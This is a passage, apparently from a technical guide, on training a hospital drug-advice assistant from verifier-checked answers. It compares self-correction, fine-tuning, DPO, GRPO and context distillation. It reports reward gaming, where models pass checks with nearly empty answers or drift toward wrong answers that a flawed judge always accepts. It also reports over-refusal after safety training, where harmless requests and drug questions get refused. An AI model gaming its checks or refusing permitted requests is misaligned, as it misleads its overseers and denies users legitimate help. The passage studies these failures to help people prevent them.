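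Stav and colleagues later studied when self-correction helps, testing five models on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. On tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge, up to 13.25% went from right to wrong, although most models still gained a little overall. The formulary clause resembles the logic task if the assistant can see the list, while the clause about contraindications is closer to the tests of expert knowledge.

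Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the trade-off:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

Here A is the share of first answers that are right, recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and harm is the share of right answers that it spoils. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 17.4% of its first answers right. Revision fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points because there were few right answers to spoil. With the same two rates, a model that started at 65% would gain nothing, and one that started at 90% would lose about 14 points.

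Zhang tested 29 models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, the neutral one least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they fixed.

A verifier avoids most of this harm because the loop revises only the answers that fail. Revision can then spoil a good answer only if the verifier wrongly rejected it, and the second check may catch the damage. This is a strong reason to have something other than the assistant check the answers, even if the assistant rewrites them.

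It may also help to present the failed answer as someone else's work. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models could correct an error attributed to another source but often missed the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced it by 89.3%. So the models seem to have had the ability to correct these errors but didn't use it.

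A stronger model can also write the criticism. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had one model criticise another's reasoning step by step for up to four rounds. The gains tended to be larger when the critic outscored the writer by more, with a correlation of 0.90. Criticism could also hurt a writer that was already good. One model scored 90.2% alone on a mathematics competition, but at most 80.0% with a critic that scored 92.7% alone.

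The evidence that criticism helps is weaker than the largest gains make it appear. GPT-5.4 Nano rose from 26.7% to 90.0% on the same competition with a critic that also scored 26.7% on its own. But sampling five answers and taking a majority vote, with no critic, reached 88.9%. The competition has only 30 problems and Chen ran each test once, so the 1.1-point difference is little evidence that the critic works better. A fair test of a critic would compare it with using the same computation to draw more samples.

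### Does training on corrections work?

Besides Ball's comparison of methods, three recent experiments address whether a model can learn from its failures. The most encouraging is Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), described in *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026). CIPO adds a second task to GRPO. After answering the questions as usual, the model is given a question with one of its own earlier answers and tries again, without being shown a corrected answer. The verifier scores the new attempts too.

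After training with CIPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model averaged 64.4% on six tests, compared with 59.8% after ordinary GRPO. CIPO generates more answers per question, so Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with twice as many samples, which raised its average to 61.1%. Using the extra computation for second attempts therefore worked better than using it for more first attempts. On programming tasks, the gain over GRPO was smaller, from 52.8% to 54.3%.

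Several details of the method turned out to matter:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full CIPO | 64.4% |
| No preference for questions of medium difficulty | 61.0% |
| Old answers from the untrained model instead of current ones | 60.5% |
| Fixed half-and-half mix of right and wrong earlier answers | 60.2% |
| No extra penalty for spoiling a right answer | 57.4% |

Without the penalty, CIPO did worse than ordinary GRPO. Some of the earlier answers the model sees are right, and it has to learn not to change them. The result for old answers agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that practice on an earlier model's mistakes doesn't help much with the current model's. For the hospital, this means collecting new failures in every round.

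Learning to correct errors in one subject didn't always help in another. In a separate test of correction, the model trained on mathematics improved from 67.6% to 75.4% on mathematics but slipped from 49.1% to 48.7% on common-sense questions. The hospital shouldn't expect practice correcting formulary violations to improve the explanations of contraindications.

*Replay Failures as Successes* instead changes the instruction to fit the answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary in under 100 words, in French, with no bullet points, and the model writes a short French summary with bullet points. The method deletes the clause about bullet points and rewards the answer as a success for the shorter instruction, but still counts it as a failure for the original. By comparing the two cases, the model can learn which words of the instruction it ignored. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) used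 this idea earlier with an agent in a simple simulated world. The agent learned to describe what it had done, and the method then rewarded it as if that description had been the instruction.

The researchers trained three small models on about 16,000 instructions with more than five constraints each. They sampled six answers to each instruction and replayed two of the failures. Across seven tests of instruction following, their method beat supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning in 20 of 21 comparisons. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 72.6% to 81.0%, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative. The same judge model scored the softer constraints in training and in testing, which may inflate the results of every method that trained on its scores. IFEval doesn't have this problem because a program can check its instructions.

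This works for constraints that change from one request to the next, but it would be dangerous for a standing rule such as the hospital's formulary, which has to hold whether or not the doctor mentions it. Deleting the rule from the instruction and then rewarding an off-list drug would teach the assistant to follow the formulary only when someone mentions it.

The least encouraging evidence comes from a pilot by Qiu and Agarwal. They had GPT-5.6 Sol mark an error in each wrong solution to a mathematics problem and write an instruction for repairing it. A frozen copy of the model in training, given the instruction and a worked solution, then continued from the error to a right answer. The researchers kept the continuations that passed a check and made sense without the worked solution, and used them in place of their usual method for 25%, 50% or 100% of the training steps.

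The models learned to predict the corrections, and the more corrections they trained on, the better they predicted new ones. But when the models had to continue from an error on their own, all three mixes did worse than the usual method. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.25 points for the four-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the eight-billion-parameter model.

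The pilot can't show that training on corrections fails in general, because it used only 25 and 20 test questions and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them before training, which left little room to improve. The drop in performance on competition problems is more worrying, because a control experiment with the smaller model traced it to the corrections themselves. The pilot also shows why a falling training loss is poor evidence of success, so the hospital has to test whether the assistant's own new answers improve.

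### When a correction teaches and when it only patches

CIPO and the pilot both trained models to recover from a mistake they were shown. CAPE never shows the model the failure, so it trains the model to get the answer right the first time. The pilot also tested how well its models solved problems from the beginning. Some mixes scored slightly higher than the usual method, but none did so consistently. None of the three experiments directly tests CAPE's way of using corrections, although they suggest what makes a correction useful.

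Corrections probably work best when they stay close to what the assistant would have written, because fine-tuning on an answer in another model's style also trains the assistant to imitate that style. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on answers written by GPT-5 lowered its scores on four of the seven tests, while reinforcement learning on its own answers raised all seven. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two methods differ in more than who wrote the answers. But it supports Ball's instruction to change as little as possible, and is a reason to prefer the assistant's own passing answers when there are any.

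The smallest change isn't always best, however, because the correction also has to show the reason. If a program only replaces "atorvastatin" with "simvastatin", nothing in the text explains the change. The assistant can memorise that replacement, but it will learn nothing about the next off-list drug. If the formulary is in the assistant's instructions, a better correction would state that atorvastatin isn't on the list, name the listed alternative and give the right dose for it. The assistant can then learn to consult the list, which should also work for drugs that never came up in training.

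The reason must also be one that the assistant could have found. When Qiu and Agarwal gave their models worked solutions to questions they had failed 12 times, the models got between 41% and 64% of their new answers right. But a third of the confirmed improvements closely copied the supplied solution, and fewer than half stood on their own as explanations. On another set of problems, 87.5% stood on their own, so this failure may be most common on the questions that most need correction.

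A good correction doesn't show that the corrector understood the mistake. Given the worked solution, the same models could usually continue from an error to a right answer, but when asked directly, they identified only 13% to 26% of the faulty passages as faulty. They may have solved the problem again with the solution's help.

A hospital corrector could go wrong in the same way if it reads the patient's full record while the assistant sees only the doctor's question. It might add a warning about an ulcer that the doctor didn't mention. The warning is true and the answer passes, but training on it would only teach the assistant to guess at ulcers. The corrector should either work from the same information as the assistant or replace the warning with a question to the doctor about ulcers. Before training, a pharmacist could read fifty corrected answers next to their questions and mark anything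 the assistant could not have known.

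## Training on what passed

The hospital now has a set of accepted answers and a set of failed ones. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO use them differently, and much of what a model can learn from each method follows from its formula.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to minimise

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the doctor's question with any instructions, and y is an accepted answer. The answer has T tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The token in position t is yₜ, and p is the probability the model gives it after reading the question and the tokens before it. The sum covers every token in the answer. The question's tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to write only answers.

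A token to which the model gave a 99% probability adds 0.01 to the summed loss, while one at 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore mostly pushes the model towards tokens it was unlikely to write. In a lightly corrected answer, these are mainly in the correction, but in an answer from another model they are scattered throughout, so fine-tuning on it also teaches the other model's style.

The main advantage of demonstrations is that nothing in the formula requires the model to be able to produce the answer itself. *OceanCoder* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs for OrcaFlex, software that simulates moorings, pipelines and other equipment at sea. Before fine-tuning, the model completed none of the 665 test tasks, so reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward would have had no successes to build on. After fine-tuning on 12,000 verified programs, it completed 46.77%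 at the first attempt, compared with 7.82% for ChatGPT-6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI.

### Pairs of passed and failed answers

DPO needs two answers to the same question, one that passed (a) and one that failed (b). It minimises

loss = −log S(β × [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a whole answer and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model can usefully move from the frozen copy, with smaller values allowing more movement. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

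These pairs take little effort to produce, but the loss depends only on how the probability of the good answer changes relative to that of the bad one. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad one to a hundredth of what it was. The bracket is then 3.9 and the loss falls to 0.52, even though the assistant is now less likely to give the good answer. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has checked.

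The pair also doesn't show which difference matters. An answer that explains a contraindication is usually longer than one that ignores it, so a model can reduce the loss partly by writing more. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, where they built a model to serve more than 200 applications inside a Russian company. Training it with DPO on instructions that a program could check made answers about 1.5 times as long and didn't improve compliance. On a Russian version of IFEval, their eight-billion-parameter model followed 76.5% of instructions before DPO and 75.0% after it. GRPO reached 80.2%, after they changed the reward to stop the model from passing the checks with nearly empty answers.

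DPO did better on open-ended conversation, where the aim was to write answers that a judge prefers. The score on a Russian dialogue test rose from 74.9 to 85.1, but the average answer grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens, and choosing more pairs with short preferred answers barely helped. GRPO with a length penalty and a tighter limit on how far the model could drift scored 86.0, with answers averaging 1,220 tokens. The results come from one model family and one company, so they don't rule out DPO for the hospital. But answer length is probably worth measuring alongside the violation rate, especially if the corrected answers tend to be longer than the failures.

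### A group of eight answers

GRPO turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Suppose the assistant answers a question eight times and two answers pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

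| Answers | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that pass | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Six that fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero, so each answer with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If seven of the eight answers had passed, each would have had an advantage of 0.38, and the one that failed would have had an advantage of −2.65.

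Training then adjusts the model to maximise the average, over all tokens in the group, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. "Clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, there is no further gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a passing answer or lowering it by more than 20% in a failed one. This limits how much one small group of answers can change the model before it writes new ones. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model.

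GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer fails because of a single off-list drug, GRPO also lowers the probability of its two hundred harmless words. Training on the group's passing answers, which contain many of the same words, raises their probability again, so over many groups the probability of the drug's name should fall more than that of the harmless words.

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The objective then stays the same however the model changes, so the group provides no training signal about the task. A penalty for moving away from the reference model would still apply, but it would only pull the model back toward where it started.

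Groups in which all eight answers pass or all eight fail become common when the pass rate is very high or very low. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the share of such groups is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90%, and 92% when p is either 99% or 1%. GRPO therefore learns quickly from questions the assistant sometimes gets right and slows down as violations become rare. For a safety rule, this slowdown may come well before violations are rare enough for the hospital.

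Its advantages over demonstrations come from the same comparison. Training on a failed answer makes whatever the model did wrong less likely, even if nobody has written a correction. Because the model wrote all the answers recently, training addresses the model's current mistakes.

### What reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune first, run reinforcement learning afterwards and report only the total gain, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured each stage's contribution separately in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,877 tasks in which a model has to diagnose a failed training job from its settings and logs. They also wrote a program that grades the answers, giving partial credit for each correct part of the diagnosis. They used 1,200 of the tasks for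 training and the rest for testing.

In a pilot with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning for one pass through the correct answers raised the average score on the hard test tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO from the same starting point raised it to 0.314. Because that was a short run, Sagtani and Garg extended it to 60 steps and also ran GRPO after a longer period of fine-tuning. They settled on the main comparisons and the wording of their conclusions before the full run.

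| Model | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Adding GRPO to fine-tuning raised scores by 0.22 points out of 100 on the kinds of hard task chosen for the comparison (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and by 0.33 points on the unfamiliar forms (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for luck in training. Each model was trained only once, so even the second gain could easily disappear if the training were repeated.

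The likely reason is that fine-tuning left errors that the model made every time. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks the fine-tuned model hadn't fully solved, its three test answers got identical scores, which would leave GRPO no difference in scores to learn from. The model still had plenty of room to improve, as it was 17.2 points short of a perfect score.

The study favours demonstrations because the program that generated the tasks also supplied flawless answers. The hospital's corrected answers will be worse and fewer. Sixty steps is also a short training run, and a larger model might have found more of the right answers by itself. But when good demonstrations are available, it seems sensible to fine-tune first and then require that reinforcement learning improve on the fine-tuned model, rather than only on the untrained one.

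In *OceanCoder*, the later stage did help. Xue and colleagues ran GRPO on the fine-tuned model, using 150 task descriptions, and the share of test tasks completed rose from 46.77% to 51.43%. Their reward was 0 for a program with faulty code, 0.1 if the code was sound but the simulation or its files failed, 0.4 if the simulation ran but broke an engineering requirement, and 1 for full success. With a pass-or-fail reward, the share was 46.47%, no better than with fine-tuning alone.

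The graded reward distinguishes between kinds of failure, so the model can still learn from a group in which every program fails. In the training records, 32.4% of groups contained differences in reward, compared with 26.9% under pass-or-fail scoring. That increase is modest for explaining a five-point gap in test scores. Each score also comes from three rounds of testing on a single trained model, so a second training run might give a different gap.

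Nearly all the improvement came from familiar tasks with new numbers, where success rose from 80.78% to 88.83%. On tasks that changed the structure being modelled, success rose only from 10.69% to 11.25%. GRPO seems to have made the model more reliable here at what it could already do, but it had little chance to do more because the 150 descriptions came from the same sources as the fine-tuning data.

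The hospital can run a small test to see whether GRPO is worth trying. After fine-tuning, it has the assistant answer a few hundred questions eight times each and runs the verifier on the answers. Questions with mixed results are useful for GRPO. A question the assistant fails all eight times needs a corrected answer or a reward that gives partial credit. For contraindications, the reward could give some credit for naming the right risk without explaining it, as long as full credit still requires the explanation.

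### Whether to leave the rules in the prompt

Whichever method it uses, the hospital has to decide whether to include the rules in the training prompts. If it does, the assistant learns to apply rules it is shown. Alternatively, the hospital can generate good answers with the rules in the prompt, then delete the rules before training so that the assistant has to store them in its weights. Researchers call this second option context distillation.

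OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied it to safety rules for the company's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. The procedure goes like this:

1. Put the safety rules relevant to a request into the instructions, and have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer.
2. Have a reward model that can read the rules score the results, and discard the poor ones.
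3. Delete the rules from the instructions and fine-tune on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the same reward model, which still has the rules.

The reasoning refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them and work out what they require. Constitutional AI used its principles to produce training data but didn't teach the model their text. The o1 model, trained on such reasoning, resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from teaching the rules.

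OpenAI later used the method on an open model, gpt-oss-20b, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). Other groups have tried it on smaller models with mixed results. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base model, which suggests that the training masks earlier behaviour without fully removing it.

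Smaller models may also learn to treat any mention of a rule as a reason to refuse. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on STAR-1, an existing dataset of reasoning that cites safety rules. The model's average score on safety tests rose from 68.9% to 91.2%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 5.1% to 18.9%. A hospital assistant trained this way might refuse to discuss any drug with a serious contraindication.

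Their alternative keeps the rules in a separate document, which the model can choose when to look up. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, this model scored 99.0% on safety and refused 4.3% of harmless requests. Looking up the rules doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the same model still refused 15.0% with fine-tuning alone. Most of the drop came during reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded answering harmless requests. The judge that gave those rewards also graded the tests.

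When a prompt gives general guidance, training a model to answer as if it had the prompt, then removing it, can work better than keeping it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model answer without the prompt and trained it to match, token by token, the probabilities of a copy that was given the prompt. Other software had already optimised the prompts for answering medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 68.4% right without its prompt, 72.2% with it and 76.7% after training with the prompt removed. Ordinary context distillation, which trains on answers written by the copy with the prompt, reached 75.2%. Training used thousands of similar questions, which probably explains part of the trained models' lead over the prompted one.

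Long rulebooks are harder to absorb. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, compared the two approaches on invented rulebooks with nested conditions. Their best method first trained the model on paraphrases of the rules, questions about them and simulated cases, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the most complex rules:

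| Test | Rules in the prompt | Trained in, 1,000 examples | Trained in, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 53% | 16% | 47% |
| Obeying a new rule that overrides an old one | 53% | 9% | 25% |
| Answering questions about the rules | 76% | 59% | 13% |
| IFEval | 44% | 44% | 43% |

Even training on 30,000 examples didn't quite match putting the rules in the prompt. The opposite was true for an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, which completed only 1% of the tasks with the rules in its prompt and 85% after training. Training a model to follow the rules therefore makes most sense when it can't use them from the prompt, or when the prompt is too long to send every time.

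The second row of the table matters most for the formulary, because hospitals change their drug lists. An assistant that learned the old list in training may keep using it even when its instructions contain the new one. The list should stay in the prompt during both training and use, and the training questions should come with different versions of it, so that the assistant can pass only by reading the one provided. The way to explain a contraindication changes much less often, so the hospital could train the assistant to do that with the instructions removed.

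If it does, it should decide whether to leave those instructions out when the model is in use too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the original prompt back after training a model to do without it. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and the models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. Ordinary distillation trains only the answers given without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain the answers given with it. The researchers added a penalty whenever the model's answers with and without the prompt differed. The share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt returned then fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The penalty suits guidance that never changes, but it would be wrong for a formulary, because it teaches the model to answer as if the prompt weren't there.

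### Watching for lost abilities

Training an assistant on thousands of answers about drugs can make it worse at summarising notes or drafting letters. Researchers call this forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families. It found that reinforcement learning reached high scores on the new task with much less forgetting, mainly because it trains on the model's own current outputs.

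*RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion by separately varying whether the training answers came from the model itself and whether training also used wrong answers. Only the source of the answers made an important difference. Forgetting also increased with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much the probabilities they give to answers differ. A program can calculate this divergence from the hospital's own questions, so it can provide a warning of forgetting before anyone tests the model's other abilities.

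Fine-tuning in the loop can provide some of the same protection. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that collecting fresh outputs at the start of each pass through the data may be enough, and the loop does something close to this when it samples new answers every round. The protection applies to the assistant's own accepted answers and probably less to corrections written by another model, so the hospital should track how much of the accepted set comes from each.

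Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent all side effects. Tsymboi and colleagues used GRPO to train three versions of one fine-tuned model, one each for general conversation, following instructions and calling software tools. The tool-calling version improved from 58.2 to 66.7 on a Russian test of tool calling, but fell from 66.0 to 62.7 on the company's test of ordinary requests. When they trained the same starting model on all three rewards at once, its instruction-following score fell from 78.7% to 77.0%.

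They merged the weights of the three versions into one model. The merged model kept about nine tenths of the gain in Russian tool calling and three quarters of the gain on ordinary requests, but less than a third of the gain in instruction following. The instruction-following score had risen to 82.7% before the merge and fell to 79.9% after it. If the hospital trains separate versions for the formulary and for contraindications, it will have to measure violations again after any merge.

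A general benchmark can miss serious losses. In Liu and colleagues' results, the IFEval score hardly moved while the model's ability to answer questions about the rules fell from 59% to 13%. Training on more examples had made the model better at the tasks but worse at saying what the rules were. The hospital's equivalent would be an assistant that recommends the right drugs but can't tell a doctor whether a particular drug is on the list.

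The hospital should therefore build its own set of questions before the first round. The set should cover the assistant's other jobs, questions about the rules, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and instructions that conflict with habits the training encourages, such as a request for a one-line answer. After each round, the new model answers the same questions, and someone compares its results with the old model's, question by question. If 20 answers out of 500 have gone from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, the average won't have changed, but the 20 new failures may all concern children's doses. Running the old model twice on the same questions shows how many changes to expect from chance.

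## Repeating the loop and deciding when to stop

After one round, the hospital has a better assistant and can run the loop again with it. The improvement from another round depends mainly on the verifier, and a short derivation shows why.

Suppose the assistant gives answer y to some question with probability p(y), and the verifier accepts y with probability a(y). The share of y in the accepted set is then proportional to p(y) × a(y). If training makes the assistant reproduce the accepted set exactly, that share becomes the new probability of y, and the next round multiplies it by a(y) again. After n rounds,

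pₙ(y) ∝ p₀(y) × a(y)ⁿ

where p₀ is the starting probability and ∝ means "is proportional to", because the probabilities of all the answers must still add up to 1. The loop therefore converges on whatever the verifier accepts most reliably, which may or may not be what the hospital wants.

Real training never copies the accepted set exactly, and the formula leaves out corrections. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for generators retrained on the outputs that people pick. Such a generator eventually produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs it could already produce. When people choose from many outputs at a time, n rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/n for moving away from the starting model, so each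 extra round lets the generator move further from that model.

### What repetition does to errors

The judge from MATH-500 accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, so filtering with it multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.5. If its errors are random, meaning that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, the odds rise by the same factor in every round. A model that starts out right 10% of the time would then reach 22%, 41%, 63% and 81% over four rounds. With random errors, even an accepted set that is only 22% right is useful for training, because accuracy keeps rising in later rounds.

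An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, even if the verifier would always accept it. In practice, very rare answers also stay rare, because a round that samples eight answers per question will almost never include one with a probability of one in 100,000. Corrections and pharmacists' own answers avoid this problem by adding answers to the accepted set that the assistant would not have given.

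The third case is a wrong answer that always passes. The assistant might list every common contraindication of a drug without saying which one applies to the patient, and the judge might accept this every time. Suppose such answers start at 1%, right answers at 60% and other wrong answers at 39%, with the judge's usual acceptance rates for the last two:

| Rounds | Right | Wrong but always accepted | Share the judge passes |
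|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 3.9% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 85.2% |
| 24 | 46.3% | 53.7% | 92.5% |

The share of right answers peaks in round 5 and then falls, and by round 24 the bad answer is more common than right answers. The share of answers that the judge passes rises the whole time, so anyone who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

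Few people will run 24 rounds, but a stricter judge makes the crossover happen sooner. If the judge accepted only half of the right answers, the bad answer would overtake them in round 6. Rejecting good answers does little harm in a single round, but the harm builds up over many rounds if the judge always accepts a particular kind of bad answer.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model. Retraining on filtered outputs pulls the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct, and a stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Filtering was still far better than not filtering. An image generator first trained on only 500 handwritten digits drew clearer ones after 40 rounds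 of filtered retraining, while a copy retrained without filtering got much worse.

### When errors only slow learning

GRPO also learns from failures, so it needs its own analysis. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built one around a single number:

J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

For the MATH-500 judge, J is 0.838 − 0.336, or about 0.5. A verifier that guesses has a J of zero. In its simplest form, their equation for w, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question, is

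dw/dt = −η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of training and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning down but don't change where it ends.

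They tested this by having Qwen2.5-3B write Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier and a known share of the verdicts flipped at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
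| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The break at zero is clear, but the claim about the endpoint is less certain. The runs with a J of 0.3 stopped well short of 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to show where those runs would have ended.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differed little under GRPO but would differ enormously under supervised fine-tuning. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers gives a pure accepted set even if it rejects 70% of the right ones, whereas a verifier that accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones improves the odds of a right answer by a factor of only 1.4 per round. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) supports this for models that learn from their own filtered code. Its experiments changed the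 filter while keeping the training method fixed, and identified the purity of the accepted answers as the cause of the difference in results.

A more serious limit is that the flips were random, so the model could not learn to trigger them. A judge can have a J of 0.5 overall and still favour one kind of wrong answer. In the 24-round example, the judge accepts right answers 83.8% of the time and the bad answer every time, so J is −0.16 when only those answers are compared.

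*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors of this kind in a checker for long sums, then used it to train two small models. With a perfect checker, their accuracy would have risen from about 20% to 90%. Random errors only delayed this improvement, as Rad and colleagues predict, and so did always rejecting right answers in a certain format. Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were only close, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving because almost every answer earned full reward. Other planted errors drove accuracy close to zero, even when the checker rarely made them at the start.

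The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low. The hospital should therefore check which wrong answers its judge repeatedly accepts, as well as how many it accepts. Models have also found wrong answers that real verifiers repeatedly accept.

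Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but the runs that had collapsed needed it in every second step. This is a reason for the hospital to train on some of the answers that pharmacists label in each round's audit.

### When the verifier has nothing left to teach

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured before any training how much a round could improve a model. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If three of five answers are right, and the verifier accepts three of which two are right, the gap is 66.7% − 60%, or 6.7 points. For the MATH-500 judge and a model that is right half of the time, it is 21 points. If training copies the accepted set perfectly, the round will raise the model's accuracy by the size of the gap.

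They had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judge their own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained them on the answers they accepted. The gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When they used a cruder verdict, based on the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", the gap was gone after one round.

Random errors would not make the gap fall so quickly. In the example that starts at 10%, the gap is 12 points in the first round and 18 in the fourth. The quick fall suggests that the models' misjudgments were concentrated on particular answers. Training soon removed the mistakes a model could recognise, leaving mostly mistakes it accepted as readily as right answers. Song and colleagues also suspect that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

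Some tasks have almost no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller models had almost no gap. Checking a warning that naproxen is dangerous for a patient with an ulcer depends on recalling a fact, so it is closer to trivia than to sudoku. An assistant that grades its own warnings without a drug reference will probably gain little from repeating the loop.

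Majority voting can still make self-judgment more useful. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asked a small Gemma model for several verdicts on each solution to a logic puzzle and kept only the cases with a clear majority. The higher the required majority, the more accurate the verdicts were, and the model judged better after one round of training.

Song and colleagues also found that, in the first round, the accuracy of two models rose by more than the gap. The models had learned to put their answers in the format the test expected, which removed errors unrelated to mathematics. A jump in the hospital's first round could have a similar cause, such as drug names that are easier to parse.

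### Losing variety

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. Over the same rounds, the Qwen models' pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The fall means that the models stopped giving some right answers that they used to give occasionally.

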